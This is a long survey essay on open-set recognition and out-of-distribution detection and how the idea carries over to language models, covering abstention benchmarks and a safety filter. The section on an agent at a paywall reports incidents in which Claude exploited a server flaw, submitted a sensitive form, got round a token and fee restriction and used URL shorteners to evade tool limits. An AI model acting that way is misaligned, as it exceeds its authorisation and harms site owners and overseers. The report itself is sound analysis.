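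They treat whatever the oracle misses on new photographs as irreducible error, so an oracle with an AUROC of 0.95 leaves an error of 5%. On the harder collections, the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the two groups for any of the four networks in the main comparison. The error fell only slowly as networks got larger. The largest of twelve networks, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

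"Irreducible" is a little too strong. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary, so if the known inputs formed a ring around the unknown ones, it would do no better than chance, while a distance rule could separate them perfectly. The figure also applies to only one layer of one network, and a second network may retain information that the first discarded. But the oracle has a large advantage because it has access to the unknown classes, and it beat the best of six ordinary detectors on every network.

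Much of the remaining gap came from features unrelated to the difference between known and unknown inputs. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on the features of known and unknown inputs together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis detector its best result. This raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

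Features that don't distinguish an unknown class from the known ones can make it much harder to detect by distance. Suppose the known data vary independently in 512 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unknown class differs by 5 in one of them. The squared distance of a known input from its class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The average for unknown inputs is only 25 higher, so the AUROC is about 0.7. If the detector uses only 32 features, including the one that differs, the average for known inputs falls to 32 and the standard deviation to 8. The average for unknown inputs is still 25 higher, but the AUROC rises to about 0.95 because the distances vary less.

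However, the detector's designer has to know which 32 features to keep. Li and colleagues chose directions that helped one vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD photographs, but its AUROC on Textures and iNaturalist fell. In the example, the detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 on an unknown class that differed only in a discarded feature. Two methods are meant to discount irrelevant directions using only known data. On vision transformers, they improved little on the plain Mahalanobis distance or did worse.

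### Far away or from another source?

Li and colleagues argue that a designer needs to know whether an input is more likely to come from another source than from the known data, and that distance doesn't measure this. A hairless cat may be far from the training cats and still be a cat, while a dog can be close to them. The answer depends on how common unknown inputs are at that point relative to known ones, which is the same ratio as in the ideal rule of Narasimhan and colleagues. A model of the known data gives only how common the known inputs are.

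In one example, known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking them by value, with larger values treated as more suspicious, gives 0.92, the best possible result. But this second ranking treats an input at −4 as very safe, although known inputs hardly ever occur there.

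If the unknown inputs in the example were centred on −2 instead, ranking by position would score 0.08, while ranking by distance would still score 0.86. A designer who doesn't know which side the unknowns will come from would therefore be sensible to choose distance. But this assumes that the unknowns lie outside the known data. If they were centred on 0 with half the spread, distance would score 0.30, worse than guessing. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about the unknown distributions.

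Describing the known data more accurately doesn't necessarily improve detection. Li and colleagues started with the covariance matrix that best fitted the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 and moved it step by step towards one with equal variance in every direction. The fit got worse at each step, but detection of ImageNet-OOD photographs improved.

### Better classifiers also reject better

Well before this critique, Vaze, Han and colleagues questioned in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) whether specialised rejection methods were worthwhile. They trained a small network in three ways, one ordinary and two designed for open set recognition, on the standard benchmarks of digits and small photographs. Across these tests, accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones correlated at 0.95. On ImageNet, across many types of network, the correlation was 0.63 for unknown classes that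 differed greatly from the known ones and 0.88 for similar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Vaze and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied image distortions and label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. They also scored inputs by the highest logit instead of the highest softmax probability. Unlike the softmax probability, the logit reflects the length of the feature vector, which is often shorter for unknown inputs. On TinyImageNet, a benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, the classifier's AUROC rose from the previously reported 0.577 to 0.830. The improved classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When one of the leading specialised methods received the same training improvements, the average difference between it and the improved classifier almost vanished.

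They suggest that classifiers with lower error have more accurate probabilities, which makes low confidence a better warning. But those probabilities cover only the known classes, so this can't be the whole explanation. A more direct possibility is that better classifiers learn more varied features, some of which happen to separate unknown classes from known ones.

The correlation also weakens among the best networks. When Li and colleagues plotted 54 networks, AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, AUROC depended more on the pretraining data. Several of the best networks were pretrained on the wider ImageNet database, which is also the source of the "unknown" photographs in ImageNet-OOD. Their AUROC jumped with hardly any change in accuracy, at least partly because their pretraining had already included the unknown classes.

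Vaze and colleagues also ranked ImageNet classes outside the known thousand by their distance from the known ones in ImageNet's category tree, then used a thousand distant classes as an easy test set and a thousand close ones as a hard set. With the highest logit as the score, a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.787 on the easy set and 0.728 on the hard one. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.006, so openness, which depends only on the number of classes, is a poor guide to difficulty.

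### Missing the familiar

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) may explain why a high logit is a better sign of a known class than a short distance. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, they propose that logit scores work because unknown objects lack familiar features. The logit for "cat" is a weighted sum of features such as fur and whiskers. An unknown object usually activates fewer of them, so its logit is lower, even if the network has no feature for what is new about the object. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures from those classes activated about ten features above a level of 1, while pictures from the other four classes activated about six.

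To check that these features belonged to the object and not its background, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, birds and trains. They then blurred the object in each test picture, left the background sharp, and recorded which features weakened. Next they examined 857 pictures of seven kinds of object that the classifier had not been trained on, such as cats and buses. Features that blurring weakened and that normally raised the logit accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. In the picture with the strongest novelty signal, the loss of these features lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other features affected by blurring lowered it by about 1.3.

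The hypothesis predicts that the highest logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to features that are irrelevant to the class in question. It did so on all five of their tests (the last two use the easy and hard ImageNet sets):

| Known classes | AUROC, highest logit | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| 10 from CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
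| 6 from ImageNette | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| 1,000 from ImageNet, easy unknowns | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| 1,000 from ImageNet, hard unknowns | 0.732 | 0.515 |

It also predicts that hiding part of a known object should make the object look new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, so a system that defers on this score would send a person many images of familiar objects that are partly hidden. A third prediction was about training on extra classes. When the CIFAR-100 network was trained on 80 more classes alongside its ten known ones, the AUROC of the highest logit rose from 0.757 to 0.886. The Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.588 with the same extra training.

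Dietterich and Guyer point out that a score that depends on familiar features can miss an unknown object when a familiar one is also present. If a picture contains a dog next to an unknown machine, the dog supplies all the familiar features, and the machine goes undetected.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues argue in *COSTARR* (2025) that unfamiliar inputs often do produce different features in a network, but that the last layer discards much of the difference. To compute the cat logit, this layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and many weights are close to zero. Suppose the cat weights are 1 for a whisker feature and 0.01 for a wing feature. A cat at (3, 0) gets a logit of 3, and an airplane at (3, 5) gets 3.05. The logits are nearly equal, although the two inputs are 5 units apart in feature space.

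COSTARR joins the feature vector to a copy of it multiplied by the class weights, and measures how similar the result is to the class average. It then multiplies this similarity by the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. One test compared 40 known photographs from a single ImageNet class with the 40 unknown ones that the network most confidently gave the same label. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the known photographs and 8.14 for the unknown ones, but the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37. That class was picked as an illustration, but COSTARR also gave statistically significant improvements over earlier methods across five large networks. Distance therefore carries some information that logits lack, provided the feature space contains it.

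### Easy unknowns and hard ones

Distance looks much better in some other tests. *GHOST* compares detectors on MAE-H, a large image network that first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. The easy and hard sets come from the wider ImageNet database, and NINCO is a collection that researchers checked by hand to remove photographs of known classes. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR@95:

| Unknown inputs | Nearest neighbours | Highest probability | Highest logit | GHOST |
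|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 0.86, 52% | 0.79, 65% | 0.75, 63% | 0.84, 58% |
| Hard set | 0.70, 80% | 0.75, 75% | 0.71, 74% | 0.81, 62% |
| NINCO | 0.84, 64% | 0.83, 65% | 0.79, 62% | 0.91, 47% |

Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of these four on the easy set and the worst on the hard one. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are unknown and the system accepts 95% of the known ones, a nearest-neighbour detector accepts 855 known inputs and 52 easy unknowns, so 5.7% of the inputs the system answers are unknown. With hard unknowns that share is 8.6%, and with no detector it would be 10%.

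The theory is consistent with these results. Fang and colleagues conclude that a system can learn to reject unknown images if they clearly differ from the known ones in both meaning and style. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes the opposite case, a "familiarity trap" in which classifiers confidently mistake unknown classes for similar known ones.

Part of the poor record on near unknowns may come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The supposedly unknown class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911 and plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937. With résumés, forms or scientific papers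 as the unknown class, Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.86 and 0.91.

These results show that distance can work well on related classes. The repair doesn't refute Li and colleagues, though, and Balachandran presents the two findings as complementary. Across 19 corrected tests on seven datasets, a classifier that learned from examples of the unknown class reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. In the hardest case, messages about Macintosh hardware, the classifier scored 0.88 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairings of known and unknown datasets for the same fault. The check flagged only one, which he attributes to real difficulty rather than a leak. Leaked classes therefore can't explain the errors on standard benchmarks.

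### Large pretrained models

Large-scale pretraining is the strongest practical answer to the critique, and Li and colleagues agree that it usually helps. Their average FPR@95 of more than 60% for confidence and logit scores conceals large differences between networks. These are the rates when the highest logit is the score:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 80% | 54% |
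| Large CLIP network | 69% | 44% |
| Largest DINOv2 network | 45% | 34% |

Pretraining cut the error on ImageNet-OOD by almost half, but the best network still accepted 45% of the unknown photographs.

CLIP is a vision-language model that learns to match pictures with captions. A user can turn it into a classifier by typing a list of class names, without providing training pictures of those classes. Each logit measures how well the picture matches one name. An unknown class is one that isn't on the list, though CLIP's pretraining data may include thousands of pictures of it.

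Open space risk doesn't fit this arrangement well, because it defines open space by distance from the training examples, and a classifier built from names has no examples of its known classes. If the designer counts CLIP's whole pretraining collection as the training examples instead, photographs of airplanes are close to the training data, even though a system whose list contains only "cat" and "dog" should reject them.

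Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore look at how the logits compare with one another. They found that pictures of listed classes usually match one name well and the others badly, while other pictures match several names about equally. Their score, LogitGap, is the average difference between the highest logit $z'_1$ and the rest:

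$$S=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}(z'_1-z'_j).$$

Logits of 9, 2 and 1 give a score of 7.5, while logits of 9, 8 and 7 give 1.5, although the highest logit is the same. A refined version averages only over the top few names, since most names on a long list have nothing to do with the picture. In tests with ImageNet classes as the list, the method did better than existing scores for CLIP with zero, one or four training pictures per class.

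Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap accepts no more unknown inputs than the softmax score does, but only if softmax uses a temperature above $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The temperature divides every logit before the exponential. For 1,000 classes, it would have to exceed 1,998. Softmax then gives every class nearly the same probability and ranks pictures almost exactly as LogitGap does. The theorem therefore adds little to the experimental evidence, and it doesn't limit the acceptance region.

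### The price of training on outliers

Another remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about a collection of images from outside the known classes. Li and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved the detection of most unknown classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outlier photographs. But it also made the network less accurate on known classes. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on shifted inputs whose labels were still valid, such as familiar objects from other photo collections or under noise and fog.

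van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, found a related failure in methods that teach a network to give background images short feature vectors, as the Objectosphere loss does. These methods did well on small benchmarks, where the background classes look unlike the known ones. On ImageNet, with more similar background classes, they also shortened the vectors of known classes that resembled the background, and accuracy on those classes fell. van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse and conclude that small tests with background data don't predict large-scale results.

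An ordinary extra background class avoided the collapse and did best overall in their tests. This result is more encouraging than the one from Li and colleagues' experiment, where a background of cups and skyscrapers didn't help the network recognize hamsters as unfamiliar. That experiment was smaller, with only two known classes and two background classes, so training put little pressure on the network to learn varied features. Presumably a broad background helps even when it doesn't include the unfamiliar classes used in the test.

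### Do bounded methods do better?

The highest logit is a useful comparison because its acceptance region is the worst possible by the standard of open space risk. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so a threshold on it accepts a half-space, the shape that Scheirer and colleagues set out to eliminate in 2013. A threshold on Mahalanobis distance accepts finite ellipsoids, but this method did worse than the highest logit in all five of Dietterich and Guyer's tests. Nearest-neighbour distance also gives a finite region, unless the system first scales all feature vectors to the same length. It did better than the highest logit on easy unknowns but not on hard ones.

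The methods that grew out of open space risk have no clear advantage either. Rabinowitz and colleagues, who include Scheirer and Boult, write that OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine were not much better than a good ordinary classifier. Their own method, COSTARR, lacks the bound because it compares directions, as the Extreme Value Machine does with cosine similarity. If we ignore the last layer's constant terms, COSTARR accepts points arbitrarily far from the training data.

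The broadest comparison, by van den Bergh and colleagues, combined five ways of training a network with five rejection scores: the highest probability, the highest logit, OpenMax, GHOST and PostMax, which divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector. The three scores that use this length (the highest logit, PostMax and GHOST) outperformed the highest probability and OpenMax, except after training that manipulates vector length. OpenMax was the only one of the five that came with a proof of bounded open space risk.

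The likely reason is that few test inputs land in the remote regions a bound excludes, as PISVM's good results also suggest. Dietterich and Guyer found that unknown inputs gather near the centre of the feature space, between the clusters of known classes. A threshold on the logit can reject them there, even though its acceptance region is infinite. A bound also would not help with unknown inputs that land inside a known cluster, such as a lynx that lands among the cats.

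This pattern isn't universal. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that in some networks, unknown inputs have longer feature vectors than known ones. An attacker can also design inputs to fall in the remote regions that a half-space leaves open. OpenMax's original test included images made to fool a network, and its largest gains would be expected on those images. Benchmarks of ordinary photographs contain few such inputs, so they can't measure how well a bound protects against them.

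## Can the idea be carried over to language models and agents?

The systems discussed so far all choose a label. A language model writes text by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picking one, adding it to the text it has read, and repeating. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so some of what it writes runs a search, fills in a form or spends money. Open space risk can be used to decide when such a system should stop only if the system has what the formalism requires: a fixed set of known classes, a space where distance is meaningful, known training points, and one correct label for each input.

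### What the formalism needs

A language model has a fixed list of tokens, but any text can be broken into tokens from that list, so an unknown class can never turn up. There is no usable list of whole replies, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ replies of 20 tokens, and nobody can say which of them are "known". For a language model, "I don't know" is one more string of tokens, rather than an option outside the list, as "unknown" is for a classifier. The model learns when to write it the same way it learns to write anything else.

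Even for short questions, distance can be a poor guide to whether a question has an answer. The answer to "In which year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" is 1911, but "In which year did Albert Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has no answer because Einstein won only one. If the features record only which words occur, the two questions share 8 of their 11 words and have a cosine similarity of 0.73. A paraphrase of the first question, "When did Marie Curie receive the Nobel for a second time?", shares only 5 of its 11 words with the original and has a similarity of 0.45. The question with no answer is therefore closer to the original than the paraphrase is. Learned features handle paraphrases much better, but they aren't guaranteed to place a question with a false premise far from one with a true premise.

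Developers rarely publish their training data, and having it wouldn't settle what counts as near a training point. Almost any short phrase resembles something on the internet, but almost no prompt of several pages resembles any one document. CLIP's pretraining data raised the same difficulty. An agent also relies on facts it has just read on a web page or in a file, which may be newer than its training data.

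Finally, the right response to a question can change while the question stays at the same point in feature space. Suppose someone asks for the current marathon world record. The wording is the same the day before a new record and the day after, but the remembered answer is right only on the first day. No acceptance region can give the right decision on both days.

### Three requests

Consider how a distance rule would treat three requests:

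- "How many 130-kilogram llamas weigh as much as 52 grand pianos of 500 kilograms each?" Probably no training document resembles this, but the arithmetic is easy and the answer is 200.
- The question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize.
- A user has asked an agent to compare printer prices. The agent has reached a checkout page with a stored card and is about to press "Place order". Online purchases are everywhere in its training data.

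| Request | Likely distance from training data | Distance rule | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llamas and pianos | Large | Decline | Answer "200" |
| Einstein's second prize | Small | Give a year | Point out the false premise |
| "Place order" | Small | Press it | Stop and ask the user |

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any cut-off loose enough to accept the llama case also accepts the other two. These cases are hand-picked, and distance will give the right answer for some other inputs, such as a question in a language the model has hardly seen. But the llama case shows that a language model can be reliable far from its training examples, because it has learned procedures that apply to new combinations. The other two show that being close to the training examples is no evidence that a premise is true or that permission has been given.

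### Treating harmful text as unfamiliar text

The closest attempt to guard a language model in this way comes from Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful text. Their system, T3, learns only from about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags whatever departs from them, so the harmless prompts take the place of the known classes. It works in three steps:

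1. Three existing encoders each turn the prompt into a vector, which T3 scales to length 1.
2. For each encoder, T3 computes four numbers. "Precision" records whether the prompt falls inside a ball around any harmless example, where each ball reaches to that example's $k$th-nearest neighbour. "Density" reflects how many of these balls contain it. The other two, "recall" and "coverage", use a ball around the new prompt, reaching to its $k$th-nearest neighbour among the prompts under test. They record what share of the harmless examples fall inside, and whether any do.
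3. A statistical model of the 12 resulting numbers, fitted only to harmless prompts, gives an anomaly score. One version uses a mixture of Gaussians and another a one-class SVM.

Precision alone accepts a union of balls around training examples, much as the Extreme Value Machine does. But proving that this region is finite would add nothing, because the scaled vectors all lie on the surface of a sphere, where every region is finite.

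Ganguly and colleagues prove that the numbers can be used to distinguish a large set of harmful prompts from a large set of harmless ones, even if both kinds occur in the same places with different frequencies. A filter must judge one prompt, which is harder. Suppose the prompts under test are all harmful and, at some spot, twice as dense as the harmless examples. With $k=5$, the ball around a harmful prompt there contains no harmless example only if its five nearest neighbours are all harmful, which has a probability of $(2/3)^5$, or about 13%. The rest of the time, coverage looks normal. The result also depends on which other prompts are in the batch.

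The table compares the one-class SVM version of T3 with DuoGuard, a specialised safety classifier. Each cell gives AUROC, then the share of harmless prompts flagged when the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The second figure is the reverse of FPR@95 as used for images, where the threshold accepts 95% of the known inputs.

| Source of harmful text | T3 | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99, 2.0% | 0.83, 75.2% |
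| Davidson | 0.99, 3.5% | 0.89, 61.7% |
| HarmBench | 0.81, 58.5% | 0.80, 95.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61, 87.6% | 0.85, 80.6% |
| XSTest | 0.58, 87.6% | 0.84, 78.1% |

OffensEval and Davidson are collections of tweets, while the harmless prompts in every test are instructions to an assistant from T3's own collection, so a detector could do very well on these two datasets just by recognising tweets. XSTest consists of short, plainly worded questions, which look much more like the harmless prompts, and there T3 barely beats guessing. T3 also reaches an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic text in 14 languages after learning only from English, but if the harmless prompts in that test were also in English, a detector could catch toxic Japanese text just by recognising the language.

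Ganguly and colleagues describe T3's 2.0% on OffensEval as a 37-fold improvement on the best baseline, which they take to be DuoGuard. But their results also include Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, at 51.7%. Compared with that, the improvement is about 26-fold, which is still large. On another dataset, Civil Comments, Perspective API did slightly better than T3.

They also adapted ten older detectors to text, including OpenMax. On the six toxicity sets, OpenMax's AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.80, and when set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, it also flagged over 96% of harmless ones. This may be partly because OpenMax needs scores for a set of known classes, and harmless prompts don't divide naturally into classes. Simpler distance measures can do better. In one comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944 and Euclidean distance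 0.733.

Ganguly and colleagues looked for a case where T3 fails. They took pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and treated the reply people had preferred as safe and the rejected one as harmful. No method they tested did significantly better than chance. The two kinds of reply had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and even the "safe" ones contained a lot of profanity. T3 did much better, with an AUROC of 0.98, against a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as study questions. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that typicality works when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions, and they suggest adding a filter that reasons about intent for borderline cases.

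That is essentially the gap assumption again, and here attackers have a reason to close the gap. T3 also addresses only one reason for declining. The question about Einstein is harmless and typical, so T3 should let it through, and the model still has to detect its false premise.

### Ordinary questions without answers

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when a question is unanswerable. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorts the reasons for abstaining into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is subjective, the context lacks a key fact, or the user's intent is unclear. None of the six is that the question is unfamiliar. In one example, a user whose dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram asks how much to give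 her. The question is ordinary, but it can't be answered without the dog's weight.

Further test questions came from maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. One might be "How many apples does she have left?", which is a very typical sentence for a maths dataset.

In their main comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families abstained when they should have. The results ranged from nearly always on one set of unknowable questions to almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

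Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. This held even for maths, where reasoning had improved their accuracy. Giving s1.1 more tokens to reason with raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but the model still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

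All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures don't describe today's best systems. The scoring relied on a small language model whose labels matched human ones 88% of the time, which makes small differences hard to trust. A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention helped both kinds of model abstain when they should, without many more needless abstentions. This suggests the models could recognise more of these situations than their default behaviour showed.

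### Where the decision happens inside a model

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for this unused information in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They first collected the tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know". Call this set $\mathcal{A}$ and the rest of the vocabulary $\mathcal{C}$. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ just before the model starts its reply, the commit-abstain margin is

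$$\Delta=\max_{t\in\mathcal{C}}z_t-\max_{t\in\mathcal{A}}z_t.$$

A positive margin indicates that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. For unanswerable questions, Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definitive answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. The margin ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the shift towards abstaining was often too small to make the models abstain.

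Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by attaching a dial between 0 and 1 to each attention head (which moves information between tokens) and each MLP sublayer (which processes each token's features separately). They adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they repeated the process twice, once with pressure to open every dial and once with pressure to close them all. Most dials followed the pressure, but a few stayed open or closed regardless. The components with those dials, typically about 5% of the total, make up the proposed circuit.

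Components that push towards answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that push towards abstaining. On this account, the earlier components build up a tendency to answer that the later ones are too weak to reverse. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold didn't eliminate unsupported answers.

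The labels are less accurate than that account suggests. Removing the components that "promote commitment" caused far more switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), although the label implies the opposite. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components evidently carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, as well as pushing the model towards answering it.

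The practical result is stronger. A small network trained on labelled examples, with the circuit's activity as input, made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 69% when the choice was based on the sign of the margin. Needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. On two datasets not used in training, the gain averaged 6.9 percentage points across the ten models and two larger ones.

This resembles Li and colleagues' "oracle" for images, which also learned from examples on both sides of the boundary. The features contain the useful information, but the small network extracts it with a learned boundary and doesn't use distance from familiar questions. Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions and left out answerable questions that the model gets wrong.

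### Training a model to abstain

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) aims to reduce wrong answers through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. For each question, the model writes ten answers and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". The training program groups answers with the same meaning, then rewards "sure" if at least five answers agree and "unsure" otherwise. Correct answers earn a separate reward. After training, "unsure" counts as abstaining.

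An and Xu trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset and tested them on three others. Their reliability score, out of 100, measures how well a trained model keeps the original model's correct answers and abstains where the original was wrong. On TriviaQA, Llama scored 70.8 and Qwen 81.1, compared with 65.0 and 72.0 for the next best method. R-Tuning, an older method, did better on the training dataset but transferred badly. It lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA from 68.4% to 26.3%, presumably because the model declined so many questions it could have answered. With An and Xu's method, accuracy was 61.7%.

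Agreement between answers is an imperfect sign of knowledge. If a model says "1922" nine times out of ten when asked when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, the confidence reward trains it to add "sure", even though Einstein won only one.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared reinforcement learning with a separate selector that decides whether to release an answer. Both started from Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, but they ran only 252 updates per model, so this doesn't refute An and Xu's result. The selector was a second copy of the model, fine-tuned to predict whether an answer was correct. On TriviaQA, compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors among the released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

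The same selector, trained on TriviaQA, did not carry over well enough to NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. It scored worse there than a system that never answers, although both datasets consist of short factual questions.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A simpler approach is to tell the model in the prompt how its answers will be scored. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $t$ for abstaining. A model should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$, which is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $1-t$. With $t=0.75$, a model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right earns 60 points, but it would earn 75 by abstaining on all of them.

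Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether open models follow this rule. The main test used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), taken from three stages of their training. At $t=0.75$, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

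For one version of a model, up to 40% of questions received decisions that no consistent rule could produce, such as abstaining at a threshold of 0.5 but answering at 0.9. To test whether the models failed only because they misjudged their own accuracy, Moon also told them the probability that a proposed answer was right. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A gradual but sensible response would have scored about 0.2.

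Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as the threshold $t$ rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a system that always abstains. For the small models, a high abstention rate mostly reflected the wording of the prompt.

Moon then had a separate program make the decision instead of the model. The program converted the model's assessment of its own answer into a calibrated probability and compared that with $t$. Raising the threshold can't increase coverage, because the program uses the same probabilities at every threshold. But when Moon applied a calibration based on TriviaQA to PopQA, another set of factual questions, it did worse at $t=0.75$ than the simple "I abstain" line. A fixed rule makes the decisions consistent, but their quality still depends on the quality of the probabilities. Conformal abstention, which sets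 its threshold from a calibration sample, offers a provable guarantee under its own assumptions.

### An agent at a paywall

Knowing the right answer may not be enough for an agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's model, Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact.

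Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), which relies on reports by Axios and The Guardian, describes a similar case, possibly one of the same ones. Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project. An old version of a Georgia state website issued access tokens to visitors, and Claude requested one without being asked to. It used the token to get total vote counts that the state normally charges for. It did not access individual voter records.

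Requesting a token, submitting a form and shortening a link are routine steps in web programming, and a model will have seen countless examples of each. They were wrong here because of a restriction that applied in that particular place. Claude should have stopped even if the state had put the fee on a completely ordinary page, and the same request for the same data would have been fine if someone had paid the fee. Unfamiliarity may have played a small part, since an outdated page that hands out tokens is unusual.

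A distance rule would also interrupt agents when nothing is wrong. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the rule's threshold accepts 95% of ordinary steps, the usual setting in image tests. If the rejections are independent, the agent finishes the task without stopping only about 8% of the time ($0.95^{50}$). In a company's in-house software, which no public training data covers, the agent might stop at every screen.

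Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a form of deferral, but it is triggered by conduct that the developers named in advance, even if the individual steps are familiar.

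### Where the assumptions do hold

Some tasks around a language model still resemble classification. In *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, Fei and Liu (2016) applied open space risk to sorting documents into a fixed list of topics. They define open space as everything beyond some distance from the centre of a topic's documents. For each topic, they compute centres from the frequencies of words and word pairs, describe each document by ten measures of similarity to those centres, and train an SVM on them. The acceptance region is roughly a ball around the topic instead of a half-space. If no topic's estimated probability reaches 0.5, the classifier labels the document "unknown".

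The method works best when each topic's documents form a roughly spherical cluster, but it assumes nothing about documents on other topics. Fei and Liu report that it outperformed earlier methods, including the 1-vs-set machine, on two datasets. All four requirements hold here: the topics are fixed, word frequencies give a usable distance between documents, the designer has the training documents, and each document gets one label.

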